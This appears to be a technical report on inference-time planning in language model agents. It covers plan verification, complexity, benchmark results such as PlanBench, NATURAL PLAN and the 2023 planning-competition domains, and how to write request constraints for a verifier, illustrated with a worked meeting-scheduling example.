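# Inference-time planning in language model agents: checking plans and handling instances of unequal difficulty

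## What inference-time planning is

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses what to do next, such as searching a calendar, calling a booking service or editing a file. Many jobs need several actions in the right order, and an agent plans when it works out that order before acting. Inference-time planning means spending extra computation on this step while the agent is in use. The agent may call the model many times for a single request, or have it write out a long chain of reasoning before acting. This does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

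Planning is one use of a broader technique called test-time scaling. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this technique as improving a fixed model by using more computation at inference rather than on training. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from test-time learning, which leaves a lasting change in the system's state, such as its stored memory. The survey adds that the boundary is not strict. For example, an agent that keeps notes on its failed plans and reads them the next day is doing some of both.

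### States, actions and valid plans

The vocabulary comes from classical planning, a branch of AI much older than language models. A *state* describes the world at one moment. An *action* turns one state into another, and its *precondition* is what must be true before the agent can take it. The *goal* is a condition on the final state. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines a planning problem as $\langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle$, with states $S$, actions $A$, transition function $\gamma$, initial state $s_0$ and goal states $G$. The function $\gamma(s, a)$ gives the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and is undefined when $a$ is not applicable in $s$. A plan $\langle a_1, \ldots, a_T \rangle$ is executable if, starting from $s_0$, each action is applicable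 in the state produced by the previous one. It is valid if it is executable and its last state is in $G$.

In the simplest version, a state is a set of facts. In *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification*, Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024) give each action three lists: the facts it needs, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. An action $a$ is applicable in state $s$ when $s$ contains every fact the action needs, and the new state is $(s \setminus \mathit{del}(a)) \cup \mathit{add}(a)$. Deletions cause much of the difficulty, because an action that looks harmless at step three can remove a fact that step nine depends on.

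Requests in ordinary language also include *constraints*, rules that the whole plan must respect, such as a budget or a minimum length for a meeting. One can often rewrite a constraint as a precondition, but users don't phrase their requests that way. A *valid plan* is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, satisfies every constraint, and contains only actions that are applicable when the agent takes them. Checking only whether the agent reaches the goal is not enough because, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out, it can do so after an illegal step.

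The literature uses *task* and *instance* loosely. In this report, a *task* is a kind of problem, such as scheduling meetings, and an *instance* is one concrete case of it, such as scheduling meetings for particular people on a particular day.

### A running example: meeting friends across a city

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), a set of planning problems written in plain English, includes a task called Meeting Planning. The agent arrives somewhere in San Francisco in the morning. Its friends are in different districts, and each is free only between certain hours and wants to meet for a minimum amount of time. The agent knows the travel times and must decide whom to visit and in what order. In the original task, the goal is to meet as many friends as possible. In the version used here, the agent must meet them all, which makes plans much simpler to check.

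In an easy instance, simplified from one published by Zheng and colleagues, the agent has two friends to meet. It starts in the SOMA district at 9:00. John is at Nob Hill from 7:15 to 11:00 and wants 75 minutes. Joseph is at Alamo Square from 16:15 to 18:30 and wants 105 minutes. If the agent sees John first, it reaches Nob Hill at 9:10, leaves at 10:25, gets to Alamo Square at 10:36, waits until 16:15 and finishes with Joseph at 18:00. If it sees Joseph first, it misses John, who leaves at 11:00.

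The printed instance has a third friend, Andrew, who is at Haight-Ashbury from 16:30 to 18:15 and wants 30 minutes. The reference solution leaves him out because no schedule fits both him and Joseph. Even with no travel time between them, seeing Joseph first would leave only 15 minutes for Andrew, and seeing Andrew first would leave only 90 minutes for Joseph, who needs 105. If the agent must meet everyone, this instance has no valid plan, and the correct output is a statement that none exists.

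In another, invented instance, eight friends are in eight districts, every journey takes 15 minutes, and the agent again sets out at 9:00. The agent could visit the friends in 8! = 40,320 different orders. A sensible first try is to visit them in the order they leave, as the table does.

| Friend | Free | Minutes wanted | Agent arrives | Meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9:00–10:15 | 45 | 9:15 | 9:15–10:00 |
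| Ben | 9:30–11:30 | 45 | 10:15 | 10:15–11:00 |
| Chloe | 12:30–13:30 | 45 | 11:15 | 12:30–13:15 |
| Dev | 13:00–14:30 | 45 | 13:30 | 13:30–14:15 |
| Eva | 14:00–16:00 | 60 | 14:30 | 14:30–15:30 |
| Farid | 15:30–17:00 | 60 | 15:45 | 15:45–16:45 |
| Gita | 17:00–18:00 | 60 | 17:00 | 17:00–18:00 |
| Hugo | 9:00–19:00 | 60 | 18:15 | 18:15–19:15 |

The last two columns are the check. Each meeting starts when the agent arrives or when the friend becomes free, whichever is later:

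$$\text{start}_i = \max(\text{end}_{i-1} + \text{travel}_i,\ \text{opening}_i), \qquad \text{end}_i = \text{start}_i + \text{length}_i$$

Except for the meeting lengths, this recurrence is the same as the one Soulignac (2025) uses for delivery routes with time windows in *Beware of the Classical Benchmark Instances for the Traveling Salesman Problem*. The plan fails at the first friend for whom $\text{end}_i$ is later than the end of that friend's availability. Seven rows pass, but Hugo's meeting ends at 19:15 and he is only free until 19:00, so the plan is invalid.

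Moving Hugo, the friend who seemed least urgent, into the idle time between Ben and Chloe fixes the plan. The agent reaches him at 11:15, leaves at 12:15 and arrives at Chloe's at exactly 12:30, and nothing later in the day changes. Of the 40,320 possible orders, this is the only valid one.

### Proposing, checking, revising

A *candidate* is a plan that the model has proposed but that has not yet been accepted. The *verifier* is whatever decides whether a candidate is valid. It can be a person, another model, the model that wrote the plan, or a short program that computes the table above.

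Most inference-time planners run a version of the same loop. The model proposes a candidate plan and a verifier checks it. If the plan fails, the agent either asks for a revision or draws a new candidate. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a typical revising version. A program turns the instance into a prompt, the model answers, and the system uses a second prompt to get a verdict on that answer. If the verdict is "correct", the system stops and outputs the plan. Otherwise it adds the criticism to the full history of earlier attempts and prompts the model again, until it reaches the round limit. For the table above, a useful criticism would be that Hugo's meeting overruns by 15 minutes. The selecting version is simpler, since the agent just draws several candidates in parallel and keeps one.

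How much the loop can gain depends on how often the model gets the instance right in a single try. The *pass rate* $p$ is the chance that one attempt by a given model on a given instance yields a valid plan. If the agent makes $k$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one is valid is $1 - (1 - p)^k$, the expression that *Give Up to Get More* (2026) uses to work out how many attempts each input deserves. With $p = 0.5$, four attempts are enough to pass 90%. With $p = 0.01$ it takes 230. (The formula covers fresh attempts only, since a revision depends on the plan it revises.)

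*Difficulty* here means a low pass rate for a stated model. Size is a stand-in for it, and sometimes a poor one. A program that guessed orders at random would have a pass rate of 1/2 on the two-friend instance and 1/40,320 on the eight-friend one, where it would need about 28,000 guesses for an even chance of success. But a patient person can solve the eight-friend instance on paper, because the narrow windows force one choice after another, starting with Ana first and Ben second. Soulignac found the same effect in larger instances. His simple search program solved every classical benchmark instance with 50 or more stops in under ten seconds each, but none of the instances with 30 or 40 stops and loose windows in a newer benchmark.

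A valid plan somewhere in the pile is also not yet a valid plan in the user's hands. Yang and colleagues split the success of any method that picks from a pool of candidates into two factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{some candidate is correct}) \times P(\text{the system submits a correct one} \mid \text{some candidate is correct})$$

More attempts raise the first factor. The second depends on the check.

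### Why checking ought to be easier than finding

Inference-time planning relies on the hope that recognising a good plan takes less work than producing one. There are solid reasons to believe this is true for algorithms.

Checking a classical plan takes one pass. The verifier starts from the initial state, confirms that each action is applicable, updates the state, and tests the goal at the end. Lin and colleagues note that this takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The input includes the plan itself, which matters because some instances have only exponentially long solutions.

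Finding a plan, by contrast, can be hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that even deciding whether an instance of classical planning has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

The proof has two halves. The first shows that modest memory is enough. To check whether some plan of at most $N$ steps leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, a procedure can try every possible state as the midpoint and check each half of the plan the same way. The halving reaches single steps after about $\log_2 N$ rounds, so the procedure only has to remember about that many states at once, although it may run for an astronomical time. For the second half, Bylander showed how to encode each step of any memory-limited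 computation as a planning action, so a fast method for all planning instances would also be a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. The result holds even when no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. To conclude that planning is hard, Bylander made the customary assumption that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than polynomial ones, while noting that nobody had yet proved it.

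The friends example is milder than the general case, because no friend has to be met twice and no plan needs more than eight visits. It is still hard in the worst case. It is a travelling salesman problem with time windows, and Savelsbergh, in *Local search in routing problems with time windows*, proved that deciding whether any feasible tour exists is NP-complete. A computer can check a solution to any problem in NP in polynomial time, but nobody knew a fast way to find solutions to the NP-complete ones. A straightforward check of a tour takes time proportional to the number of stops. The difficulty in Savelsbergh's construction comes from choosing errands that exactly fill the gaps between fixed, regularly spaced appointments, which is a packing puzzle like a much larger version of Hugo's hour between Ben and Chloe.

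Some questions about a plan are hard to answer, however. Lin and colleagues show that confirming that a given classical plan is the *shortest* possible is coNP-complete. A single shorter plan would refute the claim, but confirming it requires ruling out every alternative. The original goal of Meeting Planning creates the same problem. If a plan meets seven friends out of eight, walking through it shows that the seven meetings fit, but not whether another order would have fitted all eight. If the agent is required to meet everyone, a single pass through the plan is again enough to check it.

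These results are about algorithms, and they don't show that a language model checks plans well. Stechly and colleagues trace much of the optimism about *self-critique*, in which the model that wrote a plan also checks it, to this argument from complexity. They object that a problem's complexity should be largely irrelevant to a system that works by approximate retrieval, producing something that resembles answers it has seen. That description of language models is open to dispute, more so now that models write out long calculations before answering, but the objection doesn't depend on it. The one-pass check is reliable when the checker carries out every row. A program does this, but a model may skip a row, misread a closing time, or output "valid" after seven good rows out of eight. *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (2024) reported that the models it tested had trouble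 telling whether a course timetable respected its time and capacity limits, which a program can check easily.

### Unreliable checks and unequal instances

An unreliable check worsens the second factor in Yang and colleagues' formula. If the verifier accepts the table above, the agent starts a plan that fails at 19:00, and extra candidates don't help because the loop has already stopped. If the verifier rejects the one valid order, the agent discards the correct answer.

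The other difficulty is in the first factor, and an average pass rate can hide it. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 0.98 on half the instances of a task and 0.02 on the other half. Four attempts per instance raise the share with at least one valid plan from 50% to only about 54%, whereas they would raise it to 94% if every instance had the average pass rate of 0.5. Nearly all of the extra attempts on the easy half are wasted, while the hard half needs far more than four.

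*PlanGEN* (Parmar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the struggles of agent frameworks on complex planning both to weak verification and to the varying complexity of instances within a single task.

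## Testing what the model can plan unaided as instances get harder

Before adding a verifier or a search method, it makes sense to run the model alone on instances that range from easy to hard. If it solves nearly all of them, these additions will mostly add computation. If its pass rate falls from near 1 to near 0 as instances get harder, they are most likely to help at the difficulties where the rate is falling, since a few more attempts and a good check can change the result there. Where the pass rate is close to zero, more attempts by the same model achieve little, and a classical planner, a program that searches through states and actions directly, may be the better tool.

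The results depend heavily on the model and quickly become outdated. In 2023, researchers had good evidence that language models couldn't plan reliably even on toy problems. By 2026, one model solved more instances of a hard benchmark than the programs that had won the latest international planning competition.

### Grading the instances

The tester wants to know the pass rate on each instance, but measuring it takes many attempts per instance. In practice, people sort instances by a property they can read off the instance itself, and each of these properties can be a poor guide to difficulty.

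The simplest is the number of objects, such as blocks, people or cities. In Blocksworld, a classical planning task, blocks stand in towers on a table and the planner moves one block at a time until they match a goal. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, built Blocksworld instances whose shortest plan has a known length:

$$C = \sum_{b \in T} 2 \cdot \text{depth}(b) + 2(|T| - 1)$$

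Here $T$ is the set of blocks that the goal mentions, and $\text{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of block $b$. Moving a block out of the way takes two actions (lifting it and putting it down), and so does placing one goal block on another. One of their instances has 50 blocks in six towers, but the goal is only to get block 3 onto block 16. Seven blocks lie on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16, so the shortest plan takes $2 \cdot 7 + 2 \cdot 3 + 2 = 22$ actions. The other 38 blocks add no steps, but the model still has to work out from a shuffled list of facts which tower each block is in.

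Plan length is closer to the work involved, but it is awkward to obtain, because finding the shortest plan can be harder than finding any plan. It also counts every step as equally hard. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of $N$ disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves, but each move is trivial to decide, as Lawsen (2025) points out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*.

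River Crossing solutions are shorter and much less routine. In this puzzle, $N$ actors and their $N$ agents cross a river in a boat with $k$ seats, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it for 100 pairs with four seats, but did worst on five pairs with three seats. A simple routine works with four seats but not with three: two pairs row over and one pair rows back, repeating until all 100 pairs are across after 197 crossings.

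So the tightness of the constraints can matter more than the size of the instance. But tightness is hard to measure, and tighter doesn't always mean harder. The eight-friend instance in the running example is easy to solve by hand because its constraints are very tight.

The names in an instance also affect how well a model plans. When an instance uses words like "truck" and "unload", a model can draw on what it has read about trucks. Testers measure this effect by replacing every name with a random string, which leaves the problem's structure unchanged and makes no difference to a classical planner. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example of a model relying on familiar material in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They trained a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 40,000 solved instances from ten planning domains. (A domain is a set of rules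 and actions, roughly what this report calls a task.) The model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new instances from those domains and for none of the 500 instances from two domains outside its training. That result may not carry over to much larger models, but it's a good reason to test a model on the task one cares about.

Whatever the grading method, a run of failures is weaker evidence of inability than it seems. A model with a true pass rate of 11% would fail 25 times in a row about one time in twenty, and a model with a pass rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about as often. Even an 11% pass rate is quite usable with a reliable verifier, since 20 independent attempts would produce at least one valid plan about 90% of the time.

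### The picture in 2024

Much of the early evidence came from PlanBench, a benchmark that presents classical planning problems to language models as prompts. Its standard Blocksworld set has 600 instances with three to five blocks, requiring plans of 2 to 16 steps. When Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested a range of models on this set in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, the best ordinary language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. On a version with disguised names, every ordinary model solved less than 5%.

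Valmeekam and colleagues also tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld set, 52.8% with disguised names and 37.3% with random strings for names. They then made 110 larger instances, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. o1-preview solved 23.63% of these, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28 steps, so the standard set alone would have overstated its planning ability. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 of the original instances in about 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on average.

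NATURAL PLAN, the source of the running example, reports similar results for everyday requests. In its Trip Planning task, the model must order a list of European cities so that each leg has a direct flight and certain stays fall on fixed dates. Zheng and colleagues tested five models from 2024, and all scored below 5% on trips with ten cities. In Meeting Planning, all five scored below 10% with more than eight people. Accuracy in a third task, Calendar Scheduling, dropped much less as the number of attendees grew, probably because an extra city multiplies the number of possible orders, while an extra attendee leaves the same 16 half-hour slots in an eight-hour day. The same number of people can therefore indicate different levels of difficulty in Meeting Planning and Calendar Scheduling.

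Their scoring method is also suited only to tasks with one valid plan. They added enough constraints to the trips to leave only one solution, then compared each answer with that reference plan. On a task with several valid plans, the same comparison would mark good answers wrong.

Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, unaided, have saturated NATURAL PLAN, meaning they score too high for the benchmark to distinguish them from better systems. The smaller GPT-5-mini still scored only 88% on calendars, 24% on meetings and 2% on trips. An agent builder who picks the small model to save money therefore faces a much harder task than one who picks the large model, on the same instances.

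### 360 new instances in eight domains

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) is the most informative test of unaided planning so far. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new instances for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The instances are far larger than PlanBench's. Those in Blocksworld have up to 477 blocks, and some of their plans are more than 1,000 steps long.

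Each model received the rules and the instance in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, along with two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt per instance and no tools. VAL, a program that executes a plan step by step against the formal rules, checked whether each plan was valid. For comparison, three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per instance. They included LAMA, a common baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for finding good plans without having to prove that they were the shortest.

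| Domain (largest size) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Scorpion Maidu | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (477 blocks) | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 | 29 | 28 |
| Childsnack (284 children) | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 | 23 | 18 |
| Floortile (899 tiles) | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 | 21 | 10 |
| Miconic (470 passengers) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 | 45 | 45 |
| Rovers (29 rovers) | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 31 | 34 |
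| Sokoban (78 boxes) | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 | 22 | 21 |
| Spanner (474 spanners) | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 15 |
| Transport (49 vehicles) | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 | 33 | 33 |
| **All (of 360)** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** | **234** | **204** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more instances than any of the classical planners, and GPT-5 roughly matched LAMA. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 only 20, so nearly all of this ability appeared within one or two model generations.

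The totals combine very different results across domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 instances of Spanner, in which a worker collects spanners and tightens nuts at a gate, but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, in which several planetary rovers divide the work of taking samples and images and sending back the data. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do best where the plan repeats the same pattern of actions. Size alone would not have predicted the gap between the two domains, since Spanner has up to 474 spanners and Rovers at most 29 rovers. The classical planners show a different pattern across domains. All three solved every instance of Miconic, in which a lift carries passengers to their floors.

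One can therefore choose between a model and a classical planner separately for each task. Sending each domain to whichever of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu did better on it would have solved 279 instances, against 245 for Gemini alone. That choice relies on already knowing the results, but a modest pilot test on each task would reveal most of the differences between the two.

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer instances and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. Some of the remaining successes could still come from memory, because Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the domain from its structure alone, for example identifying a disguised Sokoban as the box-pushing game. This happened in four of the eight domains. But Gemini's net loss was seven instances in those four domains and seven in the other four, so recognition can't explain much of the result.

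The test allowed one attempt per instance, so it measures the share of instances solved but not the pass rate on any single one. It also covers only *satisficing* planning, in which any valid plan will do. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. The classical planners also ran on a single processor core and typically finished in seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 instances, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Finally, a model can return a long, plausible but invalid plan, so the 245 successes are usable only because VAL identified them.

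Bohnet and colleagues appear to contradict the point about shortest plans. On their Blocksworld instances, Gemini 3 Pro found optimal plans with more than 100 goal blocks, while the two classical planners reached their limit at around 25. However, they gave the planners only 60 seconds and arranged the goals so that each could be handled separately. When they put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the goals interfered, the model still solved about 58% of instances but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were 25–35% longer than optimal. Even with separate goals, they report optimal plans for 21% of instances, which fits poorly with their description of the model's successes as strictly optimal. The result is impressive for problems that split into independent parts, but it doesn't establish much about optimal planning in general.

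### Does accuracy collapse past a certain size?

Extra attempts and better checks can let a model solve much larger instances if its pass rate declines gradually as instances grow, but they help very little if the pass rate collapses suddenly. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse is sudden, which set off a heated dispute.

A team at Apple tested models on four puzzles whose size is easy to increase: Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, a version of Blocksworld, and Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap sides across a single gap. They collected 25 samples per model at each size and checked every move with a simulator. On small instances, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On medium instances, the reasoning models did better. On large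 instances, the accuracy of both fell to about zero, and more computation didn't help either.

Shojaee and colleagues took two of their observations to suggest a built-in limit on how far reasoning models can scale their reasoning, rather than a lack of computing budget. As the puzzles grew towards the size at which performance collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. And when the prompt included the full solution algorithm, so that the model only had to follow it, performance still failed at about the same size.

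Lawsen objected that the experiments had measured the wrong things. The clearest error was in River Crossing, where the test included puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-seat boat, which have no solution, and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to solvable sizes. They reply that their conclusion still holds, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where the solution takes only 11 crossings.

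Lawsen's other main objection was that long solutions exceed the models' output limit. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a complete Tower of Hanoi solution needs about $10(2^N - 1)$ tokens, which exceeds a 64,000-token limit at around 13 disks. But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, and eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this gap and suggested that models cut their answers short by choice, citing outputs that break off with a remark about not making the answer too long.

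Output limits may explain some failures on the largest puzzles, but they don't explain the size at which failures begin. A model that stopped to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks, though the exact point is uncertain because they ran only ten trials per size.

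Lawsen's most useful experiment for an agent builder was to ask models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. The models could evidently produce the procedure but made errors when carrying it out step by step without a program. Shojaee and colleagues reject such tests because tools would hide the reasoning they wanted to measure. That is fair if the question is how models reason, but someone who needs a valid plan has no reason to forbid the program.

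*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) supports this reading with a cleaner test. A model reconstructs a hidden logical formula one term at a time, and needs the earlier terms to recover each new one. The researchers supply the earlier terms correctly, so past mistakes can't accumulate, and measure only whether the model gets the next term. Accuracy still collapsed as the formula grew, for both small and frontier models, but not when the models could write and run code. Every long plan also requires keeping track of a growing state, though the task itself isn't planning.

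The thresholds are also probably not fixed. When Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output, it collapsed at four blocks on the block puzzle. With normal sampling, it had lasted until 30. Because changing one setting moved the limit this far, the limit can't be a property of the puzzle.

Newer models stay accurate on larger instances, and some decline more gradually. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on logic proofs of increasing size. Gemini 3.1 declined very gradually and stayed near perfect on the longer problems by the paper's main measure, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40% on the longest. In Bohnet and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved some very large instances and failed on others of similar size, a range they call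 a zone of instability. Its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the optimal plan, at about 47 tokens per step, and its failures clustered where the reasoning was longest.

Sharp drops in performance still occur, however. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found them on most of its puzzles, at a level of complexity that varied by puzzle. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested two more recent models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on building 3D scenes in which one mechanical event must trigger the next, which is related to planning but not the same. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short chains. The score fell much less when the same model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent.

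On balance, Shojaee and colleagues were right that accuracy can fall steeply, and that the cause is often faulty execution rather than limited output space. Their case for a fundamental limit looks weak, because the point where accuracy drops depends on the model, the settings and the tools. Thresholds published for other systems are therefore of little use to someone building a planner, who has to test the exact configuration that will go into service. The test is worth repeating whenever the model changes.

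### What a single score leaves out

A model can pass such a test and still lack abilities that an agent needs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, using 1,040 questions about parts of planning, such as which actions are possible now, what state follows from an action, and whether a given fact can ever become true. They then asked how many separate abilities would explain the pattern of right and wrong answers.

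The model that fitted best had two abilities, and an answer needs both:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1) \cdot \sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the language model's two abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the demands the question makes on them, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the terms are 0.9 and 0.1, the chance of a correct answer is only 0.09.

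Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning. It covers single steps, such as whether an agent that leaves Ben at 11:00 can be with Hugo by 11:15. The second, structural enumeration, covers the whole space of possibilities, such as whether *any* order of visits gets the agent to Hugo and still leaves time for Chloe. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but hardly changed structural enumeration.

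An intervention on Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, supports the distinction more convincingly than the statistics alone. On questions about which facts are reachable, the model scored 56.9% with ordinary reasoning and 70.0% when the prompt included a complete list of reachable states. When it had to write its own program to produce that list, its score fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program misdescribed the problem or enumerated the states incorrectly. Whenever the program produced the correct list, the final answer was also correct. The case for letting models write code therefore depends on whether their programs represent the problem and enumerate its states correctly.

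Scores also depended heavily on the question format. On the hardest type, which concerns whether actions can ever become possible, models that reasoned step by step scored 63% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50%, and about 3% when they had to produce the answer themselves. All the models in the study had openly available weights and at most 27 billion parameters, so it's an open question whether the strongest current systems share this weakness.

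Formal puzzles also leave out most of what surrounds planning in a working agent. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 4,209 cases, many with images or video, from 22 areas. In some cases the model had to write the complete plan and list of tool calls in advance. In others it saw what had happened so far and chose the next one to three actions. GPT-5 did almost equally well at both, with 74.5% of complete plans correct and 77.4% of next steps. GPT-4o scored 19.5% and 57.6%. The two sets contain different cases, but Sun and colleagues found the same gap on 300 matched samples.

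They also added between two and ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones. GPT-5's rate of correct complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its next-step score lost under seven points. An agent that has passed a clean test may thus do noticeably worse once someone connects it to a company's full catalogue of tools, particularly if it commits to a whole plan at the start. (Other cases involved broken tools and requests that no plan could satisfy.)

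Another language model graded these answers against reference solutions, so the percentages are less trustworthy than those from a program like VAL, but the types of error are still informative. The most common error in GPT-5's complete plans, at 16.4%, was breaking a constraint or instruction stated in the prompt. Misunderstanding the user's goal was rare, at 0.3% of cases.

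## Writing down what a valid plan must satisfy

Broken constraints are the most common error in GPT-5's complete plans, and a verifier can catch them only if it has those constraints. A *sound* verifier never accepts an invalid plan, but this guarantee covers only the constraints it was given, so a plan that breaks only a missing constraint will still pass.

### From a request to a formula

A user would describe the eight-friend instance of the running example in a few sentences: I set out at 9:00, every journey takes 15 minutes, and I want to see all eight friends while they are free. As a checklist, the request has five items:

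- The plan includes every friend.
- Each meeting is as long as that friend wants.
- Each meeting falls within that friend's free hours.
- The first meeting starts at 9:15 or later.
- At least 15 minutes separate one meeting from the next.

The formal version is a *constraint satisfaction problem*, which consists of variables, the values each one may take, and constraints on them. In *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a travel-planning system, a constraint has two parts: the variables it involves and the combinations of values it allows. Here each friend $i$ has one variable, the start time $s_i$, so the plan can't leave anyone out. If the meeting lasts $\ell_i$ minutes and the friend is free from $o_i$ to $c_i$, every friend must satisfy

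$$s_i \ge \max(o_i,\ 9{:}15), \qquad s_i + \ell_i \le c_i$$

and every pair of friends $i$ and $j$ must satisfy

$$s_i + \ell_i + 15 \le s_j \quad \text{or} \quad s_j + \ell_j + 15 \le s_i$$

Suppose the person who wrote down the requirements left out travel times. Each 15-minute journey then counts as zero, and the agent can meet Ana at 9:00. The order that failed earlier, with Hugo last, now passes. Gita's meeting ends at 18:00, and Hugo's starts at 18:00 in another district and ends at 19:00, when he has to leave. The verifier's arithmetic is correct, but without travel times it accepts five of the 40,320 orders, four of which are impossible.

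The two-friend instance would not have exposed this mistake, because seeing John first works and seeing Joseph first fails, with or without travel times. Testing a verifier only on easy instances can therefore miss a gap that matters on hard ones. A better test is to write, for each constraint on the list, a plan that breaks only that constraint, and confirm that the verifier rejects it, although this won't reveal constraints missing from the list.

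### Preferences and common sense

A plan that breaks a *hard constraint* is invalid, whereas a *preference* only ranks valid plans. The wording of a request does not reliably show which of the two it expresses. In Calendar Scheduling, for example, the group "would like" to meet as early as possible, but Zheng and colleagues used such wishes to leave only one correct answer, so a later slot counts as wrong.

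Requests also rely on assumptions the user never states. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Trip Planning request for a seven-day trip with four days in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn. Those stays total nine days, so they fit only if each travel day counts for both cities. A verifier that counted each day once would reject every plan for this trip.

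*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark built around this mixture. It has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, and the agent looks up flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions in a closed database of about four million records.

| Type | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Environment | Some routes have no transport, and some cities have no listed attractions |
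| Common sense | Use only entries in the database; leave out no key information; keep activities in that day's city; follow a reasonable route; repeat no restaurant; repeat no attraction; avoid conflicting transport, such as flying and driving one's own car; respect each hotel's minimum stay |
| Hard | Budget; room rules, such as no pets; room type; cuisine; transport to avoid |

The benchmark checks each plan against hard constraints and commonsense constraints. The user states the hard constraints but leaves the commonsense ones unstated. Cuisine counts as a hard constraint, even when the request calls it a preference. A plan passes only if it satisfies every constraint of both kinds, and in 2024 GPT-4 produced a passing plan for 0.6% of requests.

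A system that satisfies most individual constraints can still score low when a plan must satisfy all of them to pass. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) tested an agent that satisfied 92.71% of individual commonsense constraints, but only 54.44% of its plans satisfied all eight. Independent failures would give about the same result, since $0.9271^8 \approx 0.55$. When plans also had to satisfy the hard constraints, 35.56% passed.

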